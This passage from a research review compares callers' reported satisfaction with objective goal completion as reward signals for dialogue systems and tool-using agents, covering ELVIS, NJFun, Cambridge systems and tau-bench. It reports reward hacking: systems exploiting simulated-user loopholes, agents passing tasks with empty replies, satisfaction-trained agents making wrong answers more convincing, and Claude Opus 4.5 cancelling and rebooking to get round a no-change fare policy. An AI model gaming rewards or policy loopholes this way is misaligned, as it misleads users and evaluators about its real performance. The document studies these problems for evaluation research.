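| Completion report | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Objective score | 0.52 | 0.89 |

The completion report predicts satisfaction much better, although it is the worse measure of whether the task succeeded. Nobody knows how strong the shared impression was among the AT&T callers, so the example shows only that their correlations cannot establish which measure is better.

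The timing of the survey also favoured perceived success. The form didn't show callers whether the facts they had written down were correct, so an error they hadn't noticed could not make them less satisfied. A real user of ELVIS who noted the wrong room for a meeting would discover the error on arrival, but callers in the experiment completed the survey without attending any meeting.

The objective score also had a weakness, because it depended on what callers wrote down. If a caller miscopied a room, kappa fell even though ELVIS had read it out correctly. Such errors would have weakened the link between kappa and satisfaction, and in these cases the caller's "yes" could be a fairer measure of the system's performance.

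The argument that users know best is limited because, although the user may be the only person who knows what he wants, he often relies on the system to tell him whether he got it. In one TOOT task, users had to find a train from New York to Boston on a Saturday at a given time or, if none matched exactly, the one with the closest departure time. A user who found a train near that time could honestly report success without knowing that another left closer to it.

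### If satisfaction is the goal

Walker has a good reply to this objection. PARADISE was meant to maximise satisfaction, so she needed the measure that best predicted it, even if another measure recorded task success more accurately. By that standard, the shared impression is harmless, because a clear voice that makes callers happier is an improvement.

Satisfaction can also distinguish between systems whose users complete their tasks equally often. Walker points out that callers could finish their tasks with any version of ELVIS, so a reward for completion alone would have shown no difference between the strategies. This slightly overstates her results, since reported completion was 0.87 with system initiative and 0.80 with mixed initiative. NJFun, a later system from the same laboratory, also learned from completion of a recorded goal. Still, if nearly every call succeeds, a reward for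 success alone gives the system little to learn from.

The reply is weaker if the satisfaction score doesn't measure what the designer cares about. Walker and colleagues originally presented satisfaction ratings as an indicator of usability, but the survey may measure it poorly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's criticism that the questions were based on neither theory nor well-conducted empirical research. Adding up the answers makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, and it isn't obvious that answers about the clarity of a synthetic voice and the ease of finding a message do.

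People's satisfaction also responds to things a system shouldn't necessarily change. In the first weather experiment, the strongest influence on overall satisfaction was how often users heard that the information they wanted was not available (a weight of −0.69), even though that reply may be correct. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the same approach to calls with human librarians and found that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. One measure that improved the prediction was how often the speakers talked at the same time in parts of the conversation unrelated to the task, which the researchers took as a sign of rapport. A supporter of users' reports could argue that rapport is part of good service and that a recorded goal misses it, but a system trained on such ratings could also earn a higher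 reward by being friendlier without finding more books.

Walker wanted the reward to include task success, not just satisfaction, because she thought a system cannot succeed unless it helps the user complete a task. But she measured task success by the caller's report and weighted it by how well it predicted the caller's satisfaction. If ELVIS understood every request but the caller still left with the wrong room number, the reward would be lower only if the caller noticed.

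This matters more when users have less chance of noticing errors. In a study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues, programmers gave high ratings to a coding assistant's mostly inaccurate assessments. The researchers warn against optimising an agent on the satisfaction model they fitted, because they expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate. This is a prediction, since they did not train an agent, but their model contains no measure of accuracy that could counteract this effect. The ELVIS reward did include a hand-checked recognition score, and its callers were looking for a time and a place that they could have checked by opening the message.

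## The case for rewarding completion of the recorded goal

If a system's reward depends on the recorded goal, a call that ends with the wrong room number lowers the reward whether or not the caller notices. A pleasant voice or a confident wrong answer doesn't raise the reward, because the program that computes it checks only what the system delivered. For designers who worry that users will miss errors, this is the best reason to prefer objective success.

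Objective success is also exact and repeatable. Two researchers who apply the same definition to the same log get the same result, however patient or cheerful the caller was. They can also change the definition later and rescore every old call, but they can't expect reliable answers from callers asked a new question months later.

A designer can also record a refusal as the correct outcome when a user asks for something he should not get. A passenger who talks an airline's system into a refund that the fare rules forbid will probably report success, and a system trained on such reports would learn to grant these refunds. The airline can instead reward the system for refusing. This matters a good deal for a system that can spend a company's money, but hardly at all for a restaurant guide.

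### NJFun

Researchers at AT&T, where Walker had built ELVIS to learn from its callers' answers, used completion of the recorded goal as the reward for NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how NJFun asked the caller for an activity, a town and a time of day, and then searched a database. It had to learn how open its questions should be and when to confirm the speech recogniser's output. With two options in each of 42 situations, there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

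For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls while NJFun chose between the options at random. The employees all had the same six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The reward was +1 if the database search used exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise.

In one call that Singh and colleagues print, the caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope that morning. The caller named the town twice, but NJFun never recognized it and reported 11 historic sites in New Jersey that were open in the morning. The reward for this call is −1, even though the list may have included the right site. The caller rated the call "bad", which matches the reward based on the recorded goal.

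The researchers then computed the best policy from the logs, using much the same method as for ELVIS. Under this policy, the system began with "How may I help you?", usually asked a narrower question if it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low. Another 21 employees tested it in 124 calls.

| Measure (range) | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, used as the reward (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
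| Weak completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition of the three facts (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Feedback: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "It was easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

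The first row corresponds to a rise in the completion rate from 52% to 64%. Weak completion is the number of correct facts in the search, or −1 if any fact is wrong, so the Stanhope call scores 2. The third measure gives one point for each correct fact and half a point for each missing one.

All three objective measures improved, while none of the five ratings changed significantly. The three measures depend on the same facts in the same search, so their improvements aren't separate confirmations. But they suggest that a system can get better at the recorded task without its users liking it more.

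### What so small a test can show

The ratings might have stayed flat even if callers cared a great deal about success. If every caller rated a successful call one step higher than a failed one, for example "good" instead of "so-so", a rise of about 11 points in the completion rate would raise average feedback by only 0.11. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17 in either direction on the change in feedback, so the test would probably have missed an effect of that size.

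The gain in completion is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.059, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the same calculation gives a 95% interval from about zero to 23 percentage points.

The survey measured perceived success by asking callers whether they had completed the task and got the information they needed, but Singh and colleagues leave those answers out of their comparison of training and test calls. NJFun therefore offers some evidence that completion and satisfaction can change independently, but none about whether completion and perceived success can.

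The improvement was also uneven. Singh and colleagues treated callers as novices on their first two tasks and as experts on the last four. The completion rate for experts rose from 46% in training to 69% in testing (p < 0.001), while the rate for novices fell from 66% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the learned policy slightly favours experienced callers because two-thirds of the tasks took place after callers had practised.

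Another explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty. Callers did the six tasks in a fixed order, so the "novice" calls were always about a museum in Morristown or an evening cruise from Cape May. In training, callers completed these first two tasks more often than the later four, which is the opposite of what practice should produce. The learned policy may have helped because the later tasks were harder, not because the callers were more experienced.

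Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with a system that chose at random, as in the ELVIS study. To compare it with policies that an expert might design, they looked for training calls in which the random choices matched each policy. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy averaged a reward of 0.67, but the policy averaged only 0.274 in the live test. The 11 calls that matched a simple policy of always asking open questions and always confirming averaged 0.27. This figure is very rough because there were so few calls, but it is close to the live result, so it is unclear whether the learned policy was better than a sensible hand-designed one.

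### Why simulated users made objective success the usual reward

Singh and colleagues describe needing a person on every call as a severe limit on training data. Simulated users remove that limit. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that most earlier work on learning dialogue policies began by building a simulated user.

Training with simulated users largely determined which signal the systems learned from. A simulated user has an exact goal against which the outcome can be checked, but no opinion about whether the task succeeded. To train on perceived success, a researcher would first have to model how people come to believe that a task is complete, including when they are wrong.

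As in the Cambridge reward, success usually counts for far more than speed. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a dialogue can last up to 60 turns, and the system receives 120 points for success, −60 for failure and −1 for each turn. Even a 60-turn success therefore scores higher than the quickest failure. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) rewards only full completion, judged against the simulated user's latest goal.

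Some rewards give partial credit. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), the simulated user is looking for a target entry. The system receives 2 points if it ranks that entry first, decreasing to 0.4 if it ranks it fifth, and −1 if the entry isn't in the top five. It also loses 0.1 points per turn.

Researchers in this area still use human judgments, but mostly after training. For *Dialog Action-Aware Transformer for Dialog Policy Learning* (2023), researchers trained systems against a simulated user, then had people talk to the systems and judge whether each dialogue succeeded. They took the human results as support for the simulated ones.

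Objective success became standard partly because it was convenient, which doesn't show it is the better signal. A reward computed from a simulated user's goal is only as useful as the simulation, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulated users and people the major limitation of the approach.

An exact check also doesn't stop a system from exploiting faults in the simulated user. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) warns that a dialogue system can learn the errors and loopholes of a simulated user trained on data, and so turn failed dialogues into recorded successes. The risk may be greater if the simulated user is learning too. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022), the dialogue system and the simulated user both receive a reward of 1 when the dialogue achieves the user's goal and 0 otherwise, so the simulated user has an incentive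 to become easier to serve.

### Checking the database after a conversation

Developers now apply the same idea to language-model agents, which can act as well as supply information. To process a return or rebook a flight, an agent calls tools, which are functions that read or change a company's records, and a program can inspect those records afterwards. In 2024 Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

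In each task, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, and the agent has to serve the customer while following the company's policy. The benchmark lists the tool calls that a correct agent would make. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, these calls lead to a target database state, and the agent passes if the conversation ends in an equivalent state. The agent can make different calls, and the customer's opinion doesn't affect the result.

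*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this check for giving unambiguous criteria and eliminating subjectivity. The comparison always gives the same answer for the same final database, but the conversation can vary from run to run because the customer is also a language model. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of the company's simulated customers, which found that some ended the conversation too early. An agent could fail for that reason without making a mistake.

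The check also misses much of what a customer would care about. *Counsel* (2026) says that τ-bench tests whether the agent told the customer required facts, such as the price, but according to *A Matter of TASTE*, the main reward excludes these tests in most tasks. In those tasks, an agent could issue the right refund without telling the customer and still pass.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In these tasks the user requests something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. A real customer who got no reply would surely have reported failure, so in these cases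 asking the user would reveal a problem that the database check misses.

Later versions extend the method to harder settings. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench (2025), the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair instead of making every change itself. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent build a complete customer-service agent from a business's records, then scores the result with simulated customers that the coding agent has not seen.

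The verdict in such a test is a number that a learning algorithm can use directly as a reward. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, already applies reinforcement learning to agents that talk to a user while calling tools, and tests them on τ-bench and τ²-bench. If the answer key behind the reward is wrong, the agent learns from the error, and repeating the task doesn't average it out because the check returns the same wrong verdict every time.

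### Errors in the recorded goals

Several groups have found that τ-bench's answer keys contain many errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task. In one retail task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In one airline task, the key required the agent to give the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks, and training on those results would teach it to break the rules.

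Other tasks had more than one reasonable outcome. A customer's instructions might say to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, but the key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked enough detail. They estimated that errors in the data limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

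They then corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions.

| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. A developer choosing between these models by their original scores would have picked a different one.

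Fixing wrong answers in the key explains only part of the higher scores. Clearer instructions make a task easier, and some corrected keys accept several outcomes where the original accepted one, which can only raise the pass rate. Other corrections don't change the verdict. In one task, Cuadron and colleagues removed two flight searches and a calculation from the key, but these steps should not change the database that the check compares.

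Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, part of a public leaderboard, excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of similar problems, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and dates already in the past. The page cites Cuadron and colleagues' work, so its count may not be fully independent. *ReIn* (2026) also reports noisy annotations and keeps only 27 airline tasks, although it excludes some for unrelated reasons, such as needing to transfer the customer to a person.

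Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on τ²-bench's airline tasks before and after Anthropic made its own corrections to them. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% (a footnote in the same document says 67.9%) and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. A model's developer has an interest in corrections that favour it, but the original scores are close to the 70% limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, and tasks with wrong keys can't distinguish between two models that both follow the policy.

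In some of these failures, the customer got what they wanted. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the correct response in the key was to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead either cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flight. Anthropic accepts that this went against the policy's apparent intent, though not its wording, and found that the model stopped doing it when the policy explicitly ruled out any route to a change. Because of the loopholes, Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models. In one of Cuadron and colleagues' corrected keys, cancelling and rebooking is the right way to change an airport, so the same action can count as a success or a failure depending on how the auditor reads the rules.

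Sierra has since released corrected task sets as part of τ³-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page dates to March 2026. Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent errors earlier. UI-TAU Bench covers ten domains and also requires an exact match with the final database state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a second annotator checks each tool against the domain's rules and the change the tool makes to the database, and the developers keep the tool only if both annotators agree that it is correct.

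A human check of this kind can catch errors that an automatic one would miss. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests that require a system to apply written rules, identifies some errors shared by the program that generates the reference answers and the program that replays them. If both programs contain the same mistake about a baggage rule, the replay will match the reference even though the answer is wrong.

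## The case for combining the two signals

Callers overlook some errors, and the recorded goals are sometimes wrong, but these mistakes mostly have different causes. When the two measures agree, their verdict should therefore be more reliable than that of either measure alone. Between 2011 and 2016, the Cambridge group tried three ways of getting a less noisy reward for its telephone systems. They first discarded calls on which the two measures disagreed, then trained a program to judge success from the call itself, and finally went back to using callers' reports, with a model that allowed for mistakes in them.

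### Keeping only the calls where both verdicts agree

Gašić and colleagues trained two policies with a simulated user. While the first was trained, the system misunderstood the user at a rate that varied between 0 and 50%. The second received the wrong reward in 30% of dialogues. The wrong rewards lowered the success rate much more than the misunderstandings did.

This is partly because wrong verdicts shrink the difference in reward between successful and failed dialogues. Success is worth 20 points before the deduction for length. If 30% of verdicts are wrong at random, a successful dialogue earns 14 points on average and a failed one earns 6, so the difference falls from 20 points to 8. The difference was similar in the 2011 trial, where callers reported success in 94% of complete calls and 57% of incomplete ones. The average rewards were therefore 18.8 and 11.4 points, a difference of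 7.4. A system can still learn from a difference that small, but it needs more calls.

An agreement filter restores the full 20 points by training only on dialogues in which perceived and objective success agree. Gašić and colleagues trained one policy on 1,952 dialogues from the trial and another on the 1,362 of these in which the caller's verdict matched full completion. The learning algorithm used only these recordings, re-estimating the value of the actions the system had taken in them. They then tested both policies in 2,000 dialogues with a simulated user, at error rates from 0 to 50%. The policy trained on the filtered dialogues did better, although it had 30% less data.

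This is good evidence against training on raw reports, at least if the aim is to complete recorded goals, but weaker evidence for combining the signals. The filter keeps only calls where the caller's verdict matches the objective one, so the reward is objective success with the disputed calls left out. The simulated user scored objective success too. To test whether the callers' reports added anything, the researchers would have needed a third policy, trained on all 1,952 dialogues with the recorded goal as the reward.

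Callers' reports could make the evaluation somewhat fairer to the system. Su and colleagues explain in their 2015 paper that they did not want to penalise a system when a caller departed from the task. The filter would discard the Cote call, in which the caller never requested the address.

But the filter also discards calls in which the caller missed the system's error. Suppose a system completes 50% of calls when it answers at once and 70% when it confirms the request first. Callers miss every failure in the first case and notice every failure in the second. These invented figures give the following success rates.

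| | By the recorded goal | By callers' reports | After the agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Confirm first | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The filter removes all of the first strategy's failures and none of the second's, so the system learns to answer at once, as it would from callers' reports alone. Real differences would be less extreme, but the filter would still favor the strategy with which callers miss more failures. In the 2011 trial, the filter would have removed more than half of the incomplete calls but only 6% of the complete ones.

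### The 2013 system

*On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction*, by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, describes how the group next used the filter in live training. The system covered about 150 Cambridge restaurants, and some of the tasks were harder than before. A caller might have to find two restaurants, ask for an alternative to the first suggestion, or settle for Chinese food when there was no Vietnamese restaurant. Of the 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed the filter, and the system learned only from those.

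Success rates in the 2011 trial had risen and fallen over long periods, which the researchers attributed to inconsistent reports. This time the system improved smoothly. After 1,000 training dialogues, they tested the policy on new calls and compared it with two policies trained with a simulated user.

| Training | Test calls | Success (± standard error) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2 ± 1.4% | 11.6 ± 0.4 |
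| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5 ± 1.2% | 12.5 ± 0.3 |
| 1,000 dialogues with people, filtered | 410 | 96.8 ± 0.9% | 13.4 ± 0.3 |

The published tables label the third column "Success" without specifying who judged it. According to the experiment description, the researchers calculated success and average reward from feedback forms on which callers stated whether they thought the dialogue was successful, so the 96.8% is perceived success. The researchers mention that an objective rating could also be obtained, but they don't report one for the test. In training, the perceived and objective ratings had differed in 15% of calls, much more than the 3.3 points separating the best two policies.

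The test also compares real callers with simulated ones as a source of training, and includes no policy trained on unfiltered reports. The filter may not be the main reason for the smoother learning. The 2013 system based its decisions on 129 features of the dialogue, compared with four in the 2011 system, and used a new method for deciding when to try uncertain actions. Gašić and colleagues credit the smoother learning to the combination of that method and the filter.

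The filter discards calls, and the proportion varies a good deal. The 2013 system discarded 15%, while a later one needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones, a loss of about 41%. Collecting more calls could make up for the loss, but the filter still needs a recorded goal for each call, so it can't be used once the system has real customers.

### Estimating success from the call itself

Su and colleagues wanted a reward that worked without a recorded goal or a caller's report. In 2015 they trained a neural network to estimate whether a dialogue had succeeded from a record of it. The training dialogues came from a simulated user, so they knew every goal and could label each dialogue exactly.

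The network received 617 numbers for each turn:

- 21 identified the most likely type of caller utterance, such as a request or a goodbye.
- 575 gave the system's current estimate of what the caller wanted and what the two had already discussed.
- 20 identified the system's own action.
- One gave the turn number, as a share of the 30-turn maximum.

Su and colleagues chose these inputs by considering what a person would need to judge success from a transcript. They preferred a recurrent network, which processes the turns in order and updates an internal summary after each one. At the end of the call, the network produced a probability of success, and the system received the 20 points if that probability was above 0.5.

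They trained versions of the network on 18,000 and on 1,000 simulated dialogues. With the larger set, every version labelled more than 93% of test dialogues correctly, including dialogues with more or fewer misunderstandings than the training data. (The 2018 account of the same work gives the figure as an F-score.) Accuracy was still reasonably high with only 1,000. In 2018, Su and colleagues found that describing each turn with 74 numbers worked almost as well as using 617. The shorter list left out details specific to restaurants, so other kinds of system could use it.

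Su and colleagues define success as the system supplying everything the caller asked for, and they meant the network to judge calls by this definition. Its training labels recorded whether the system had met a simulated user's goal. Because the simulated user always stated its whole goal, these labels matched the definition. The researchers expected the network to apply the same definition to people who forgot part of their task, so it should count the Cote call as a success. The estimator combines the exact labels of objective success with the tolerance of forgetful callers found in perceived success, and its training uses no caller reports.

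The 93% applies only to simulated dialogues, and there is reason to expect more mistakes with real ones. The network's inputs describe the system's interpretation of what the caller said. If the system misrecognised "Turkish" as "Thai" with high confidence, recommended a Thai restaurant and the caller didn't object, the input would look like a request that the system had met. The training data included misunderstandings, so the network could learn some warning signs, such as a caller repeating a request, but it has little evidence of a mistake when the caller doesn't react.

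Su and colleagues (2018) also point out that most failed dialogues in the simulated data continued until the 30-turn limit, while real callers hung up as soon as they lost patience. A network that had learned to associate failure with length could mistake a short, abandoned call for a success.

For the 2015 live test, the researchers trained three policies with the estimator and three with the agreement filter, using 500 dialogues for each. They then turned learning off and collected 600 more calls, 100 for each policy.

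| | Agreement filter | Success estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues held to obtain 500 for training | about 850 | 500 |
| Caller reported success | 84.9 ± 2.2% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| Caller's rating (0 to 5) | 3.77 ± 0.09 | 3.94 ± 0.07 |

The difference in reported success is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. Su and colleagues say the estimator trained a policy at least as good as the filter's, and in their conclusion they describe its performance as slightly better. The saving in calls is clear either way. However, the rating was the caller's answer on a six-point scale to "Do you think this dialogue was successful?", so it is not an independent measure of quality.

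### Treating callers' reports as noisy

The estimator still depended on a simulated user. In 2016, Su and colleagues went back to asking callers whether the task had succeeded, but they used a model that could give less weight to odd answers and often made it unnecessary to ask.

The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Here the points are dialogues. To compare dialogues of different lengths, the researchers first trained a neural network to compress each one into 64 numbers from which it could reconstruct the original record. They used 8,565 real calls for this and needed no success labels. The similarity between two compressed dialogues, d and d′, is

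k(d, d′) = s² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2ℓ²) + σₙ²

The first term is largest when the dialogues are identical and falls as they become less alike. The constant s sets the overall scale, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls. The second term is white noise, which applies only when the model compares a dialogue with itself, and it represents the error in an individual report. Because of this term, the model doesn't have to fit every report exactly, so a single "no" among many similar dialogues with a "yes" has little influence. This works if callers' mistakes are random, but if they regularly report success after a certain kind of incomplete call, the model will learn that such calls succeed.

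For a new dialogue, the process predicts a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts it into a probability of success:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The system asks the caller for a verdict if the result lies between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose the mean is 1.5. If the model has seen many similar dialogues and the variance is 0.25, the probability is 0.91 and the system doesn't ask. If the dialogue is unfamiliar and the variance is 3, the probability falls to 0.77 and the system asks. The researchers initially set the upper threshold at 1, so that the system would ask nearly everyone, and lowered it to 0.85 over the first 50 dialogues.

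When the system asks the caller, the answer updates the model and sets the reward for that call. Otherwise, the model's prediction sets the reward. The noise term therefore protects the predictions from mistaken answers, but a mistaken answer can still give the policy the wrong reward for that call.

Su and colleagues trained three policies this way for 850 dialogues each. The system asked the caller for a verdict in 454 of the 2,550 dialogues, or about 18%, whereas a system that learns from every caller's report would have asked in all of them.

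### Four rewards compared

The 2016 paper compares this model with the agreement filter, the success estimator and direct training on callers' reports. It again uses three policies for each method. The figures are the percentages of callers who reported success during two stages of training.

| Reward | Dialogues 400 to 500 | Dialogues 500 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
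| Success estimator | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| Callers' reports, used directly | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process model | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

In the first stage, the last three methods scored too closely to rank, and using the reports directly did as well as the more elaborate methods. In the second, the Gaussian process model was ahead by 3.8 points, which Su and colleagues report as statistically significant. This is the most persuasive result in the model's favour, because a system trained directly on callers' reports should have an advantage when those reports are also the test, yet it did worse than one that allowed for mistakes in them.

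The margin is less certain than the standard errors suggest. Judging by their size, they were probably calculated as if every call were independent, but the calls came from only three policies per method, and policies trained the same way can perform differently. One poor policy could account for much of the gap.

Su and colleagues suggest that the filter may have scored low because it discarded calls in which callers reported success but the objective check found failure. It is unclear whether the 85% covers all the calls or only those the system kept. If it covers only the kept calls, the filter lowered the score by removing reported successes. The system needed about 700 dialogues to obtain 500. Suppose 85% of the 500 kept calls were reported successes. If nine in ten of the 200 discarded calls were too, which was roughly the proportion in 2011, the rate over all 700 would be about 86%.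 If all 200 were, it would be 89%, the same as for the estimator. The 2015 test is better evidence that callers liked the filtered policies slightly less, since the researchers ran it after training had ended.

### Missed reports of failure

Su and colleagues also compared the Gaussian process model's predictions with callers' ratings in the 2,096 dialogues for which the model had not needed those ratings. Callers rated 1,892 of these dialogues as successes, and the model classified almost all of them the same way. Callers rated the other 204 as failures, but the model identified only about half of them (a recall of 0.52). In the remaining 98 or so, the policy received 20 points for a call that the caller had rated as a failure.

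The model agreed with callers in 95% of the dialogues, but a model that always predicted success would have agreed in 90%. The researchers attribute the low recall to this imbalance. As the policy improved, it produced few failures for the model to learn from.

The way the model compares dialogues may also be part of the problem. In a plot of the compressed dialogues, length was one of the most prominent features. Failed calls of more than 15 turns were mostly close together, but other failures were spread among the successes. A call in which the caller gave up after four turns may therefore have looked much like one in which the caller got everything in four turns.

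The model could have been right in some of the 98 disagreements, because callers sometimes report failure after a complete call. In 2011, about a quarter of the failures reported with the policy trained on a simulated user followed complete calls. At that rate, around 50 of the 204 reports would be mistaken. Even if the model had corrected all of them, it would still have missed nearly 50 real failures. The published results don't show how many it corrected, because they compare the model only with the callers' reports.

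In 2018, Su and colleagues also tested a version that used both signals. They replaced the 64-number summary with one taken from a network trained to recognise objective success in simulated dialogues, while the Gaussian process still learned from real callers' reports. This version did slightly better early in training, but after about 300 dialogues the two versions performed about equally well. The researchers chose the version without success labels because it was easier to train. They again measured performance by the rate of reported success, so they could have missed a lasting gain in completed tasks.

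### Which policy completed more tasks?

None of the live comparisons answers this question, because the researchers scored the final policies by asking callers. A method that reduces false success reports in training could score no better, or even worse, on such a test. If callers miss many of the system's errors, a policy that makes fewer errors gains little in reported success.

In 2015, Su and colleagues left out the objective scores, arguing that they can mislead when paid callers don't follow the task. This is a fair objection to treating such a score as the system's true success rate, but a much weaker objection to using the scores to compare two policies. If callers forget the address equally often with both, the lapses lower both scores by a similar amount, and the better policy should still score higher. The group could also have used the measure from Jurčíček and colleagues' earlier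 trials, which scores a call against what the caller actually requested.

The missing scores matter particularly when comparing the filter with the estimator, because the two reward calls differently. The filter never gives 20 points to a call that leaves out a detail on the task sheet, whereas the estimator should do so whenever the caller forgot to ask for that detail. Training with the filter therefore gives a policy more reward for volunteering information, so the policy might complete more recorded tasks without increasing caller satisfaction.

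The 2011 figures give a rough idea of how likely an objective score would be to reverse the 2015 result. Suppose callers reported success in 94% of complete calls, and in 57% of incomplete calls with the filtered policies. The filtered policies' reported success rate of 84.9% would then correspond to a completion rate of about 75%. The estimator's policies, with a reported rate of 89.5%, would have completed fewer tasks only if their callers had reported success in more than about 76% of incomplete calls. In 2011 that share was 57% for one trained policy and 68% for the other. A reversal would therefore require a larger difference between trained policies than the 2011 trial found, although the callers and the question were different.

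Later papers from the group do not fill the gap. According to the 2018 account, the researchers computed an objective rating for each call by comparing the system's output with the assigned task, but for policies trained with people, the paper still gives only rates of reported success, or rewards. It also leaves the agreement filter out of the table that previously compared all four methods.

In *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*, Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) extended the work to San Francisco restaurants and hotels and to laptops. They too collected both ratings from paid callers. They describe using the agreement filter for training with people, and they used the neural success estimator for the last of their live trials. They studied how a system can reuse what it has learned about one subject in another, so they compared policies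 rather than rewards. They present the live results as curves of average reward, without separate rates for perceived and objective success.

The 2011 retraining experiment is therefore the only comparison in these papers that tests a combined reward against callers' reports and scores the resulting policies on recorded goals. It favoured the agreement filter, but its callers were simulated. The comparison may still be possible with real callers, because the 2018 paper says its experimental data is available in the university's repository. If the files include the assigned tasks and the system's replies, a program could compute objective success for the same calls that callers had already judged.

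## When the two disagree, which one is wrong

In their account of the 2011 Cambridge trial, Gašić and colleagues warn that neither the callers' reports nor the completion checks are fully accurate. Both depend on callers following the task sheet and asking for everything on it. Callers also forget or confuse what the task required, and then misjudge whether the system did it. So in some calls where the two disagree, the check judges the system against a goal the caller didn't follow, while in others the caller has missed a real failure.

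### Callers who don't follow the task sheet

In the Cote call, the caller never asked for the address on his sheet, so the record is unfair to the system, and the call is better judged a success. Su and colleagues found that callers depart from the set goal at least 20% of the time, and they attribute such lapses to paid callers having no real need for the information.

A caller may also change the goal because of something the system tells him. Jurčíček and colleagues print a call in which the caller asks for an expensive Chinese restaurant and learns that there isn't one. He settles for something cheap, and the system gives him the address of Yu Garden. If the sheet had required an expensive restaurant, the call would count as a failure, even though the system answered correctly and then gave him a useful alternative.

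Comparing the same researchers' scores for the assigned goal and the inferred goal shows roughly how many disagreements come from callers departing from the sheet. The researchers tested three versions of a system with 140 unsupervised Mechanical Turk workers and with 17 people in a Cambridge laboratory, where a supervisor explained how to rate the calls and checked that the callers followed their tasks. The table combines the results for the three versions, weighted by the number of calls.

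| | Mechanical Turk (923 calls) | Cambridge laboratory (408 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller reported success | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| Assigned goal met | 33.4% | 45.3% |
| Inferred goal met | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| Reported success minus assigned goal | 31.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Reported success minus inferred goal | 15.3 points | 17.7 points |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the gap between reported and objective success shrinks by about half if the system only has to supply what the caller requested. In the laboratory, this change makes almost no difference, presumably because the supervisor kept callers to their tasks. A gap of 15 to 18 points remains in both groups, and callers' departures from their assigned tasks can't easily explain it.

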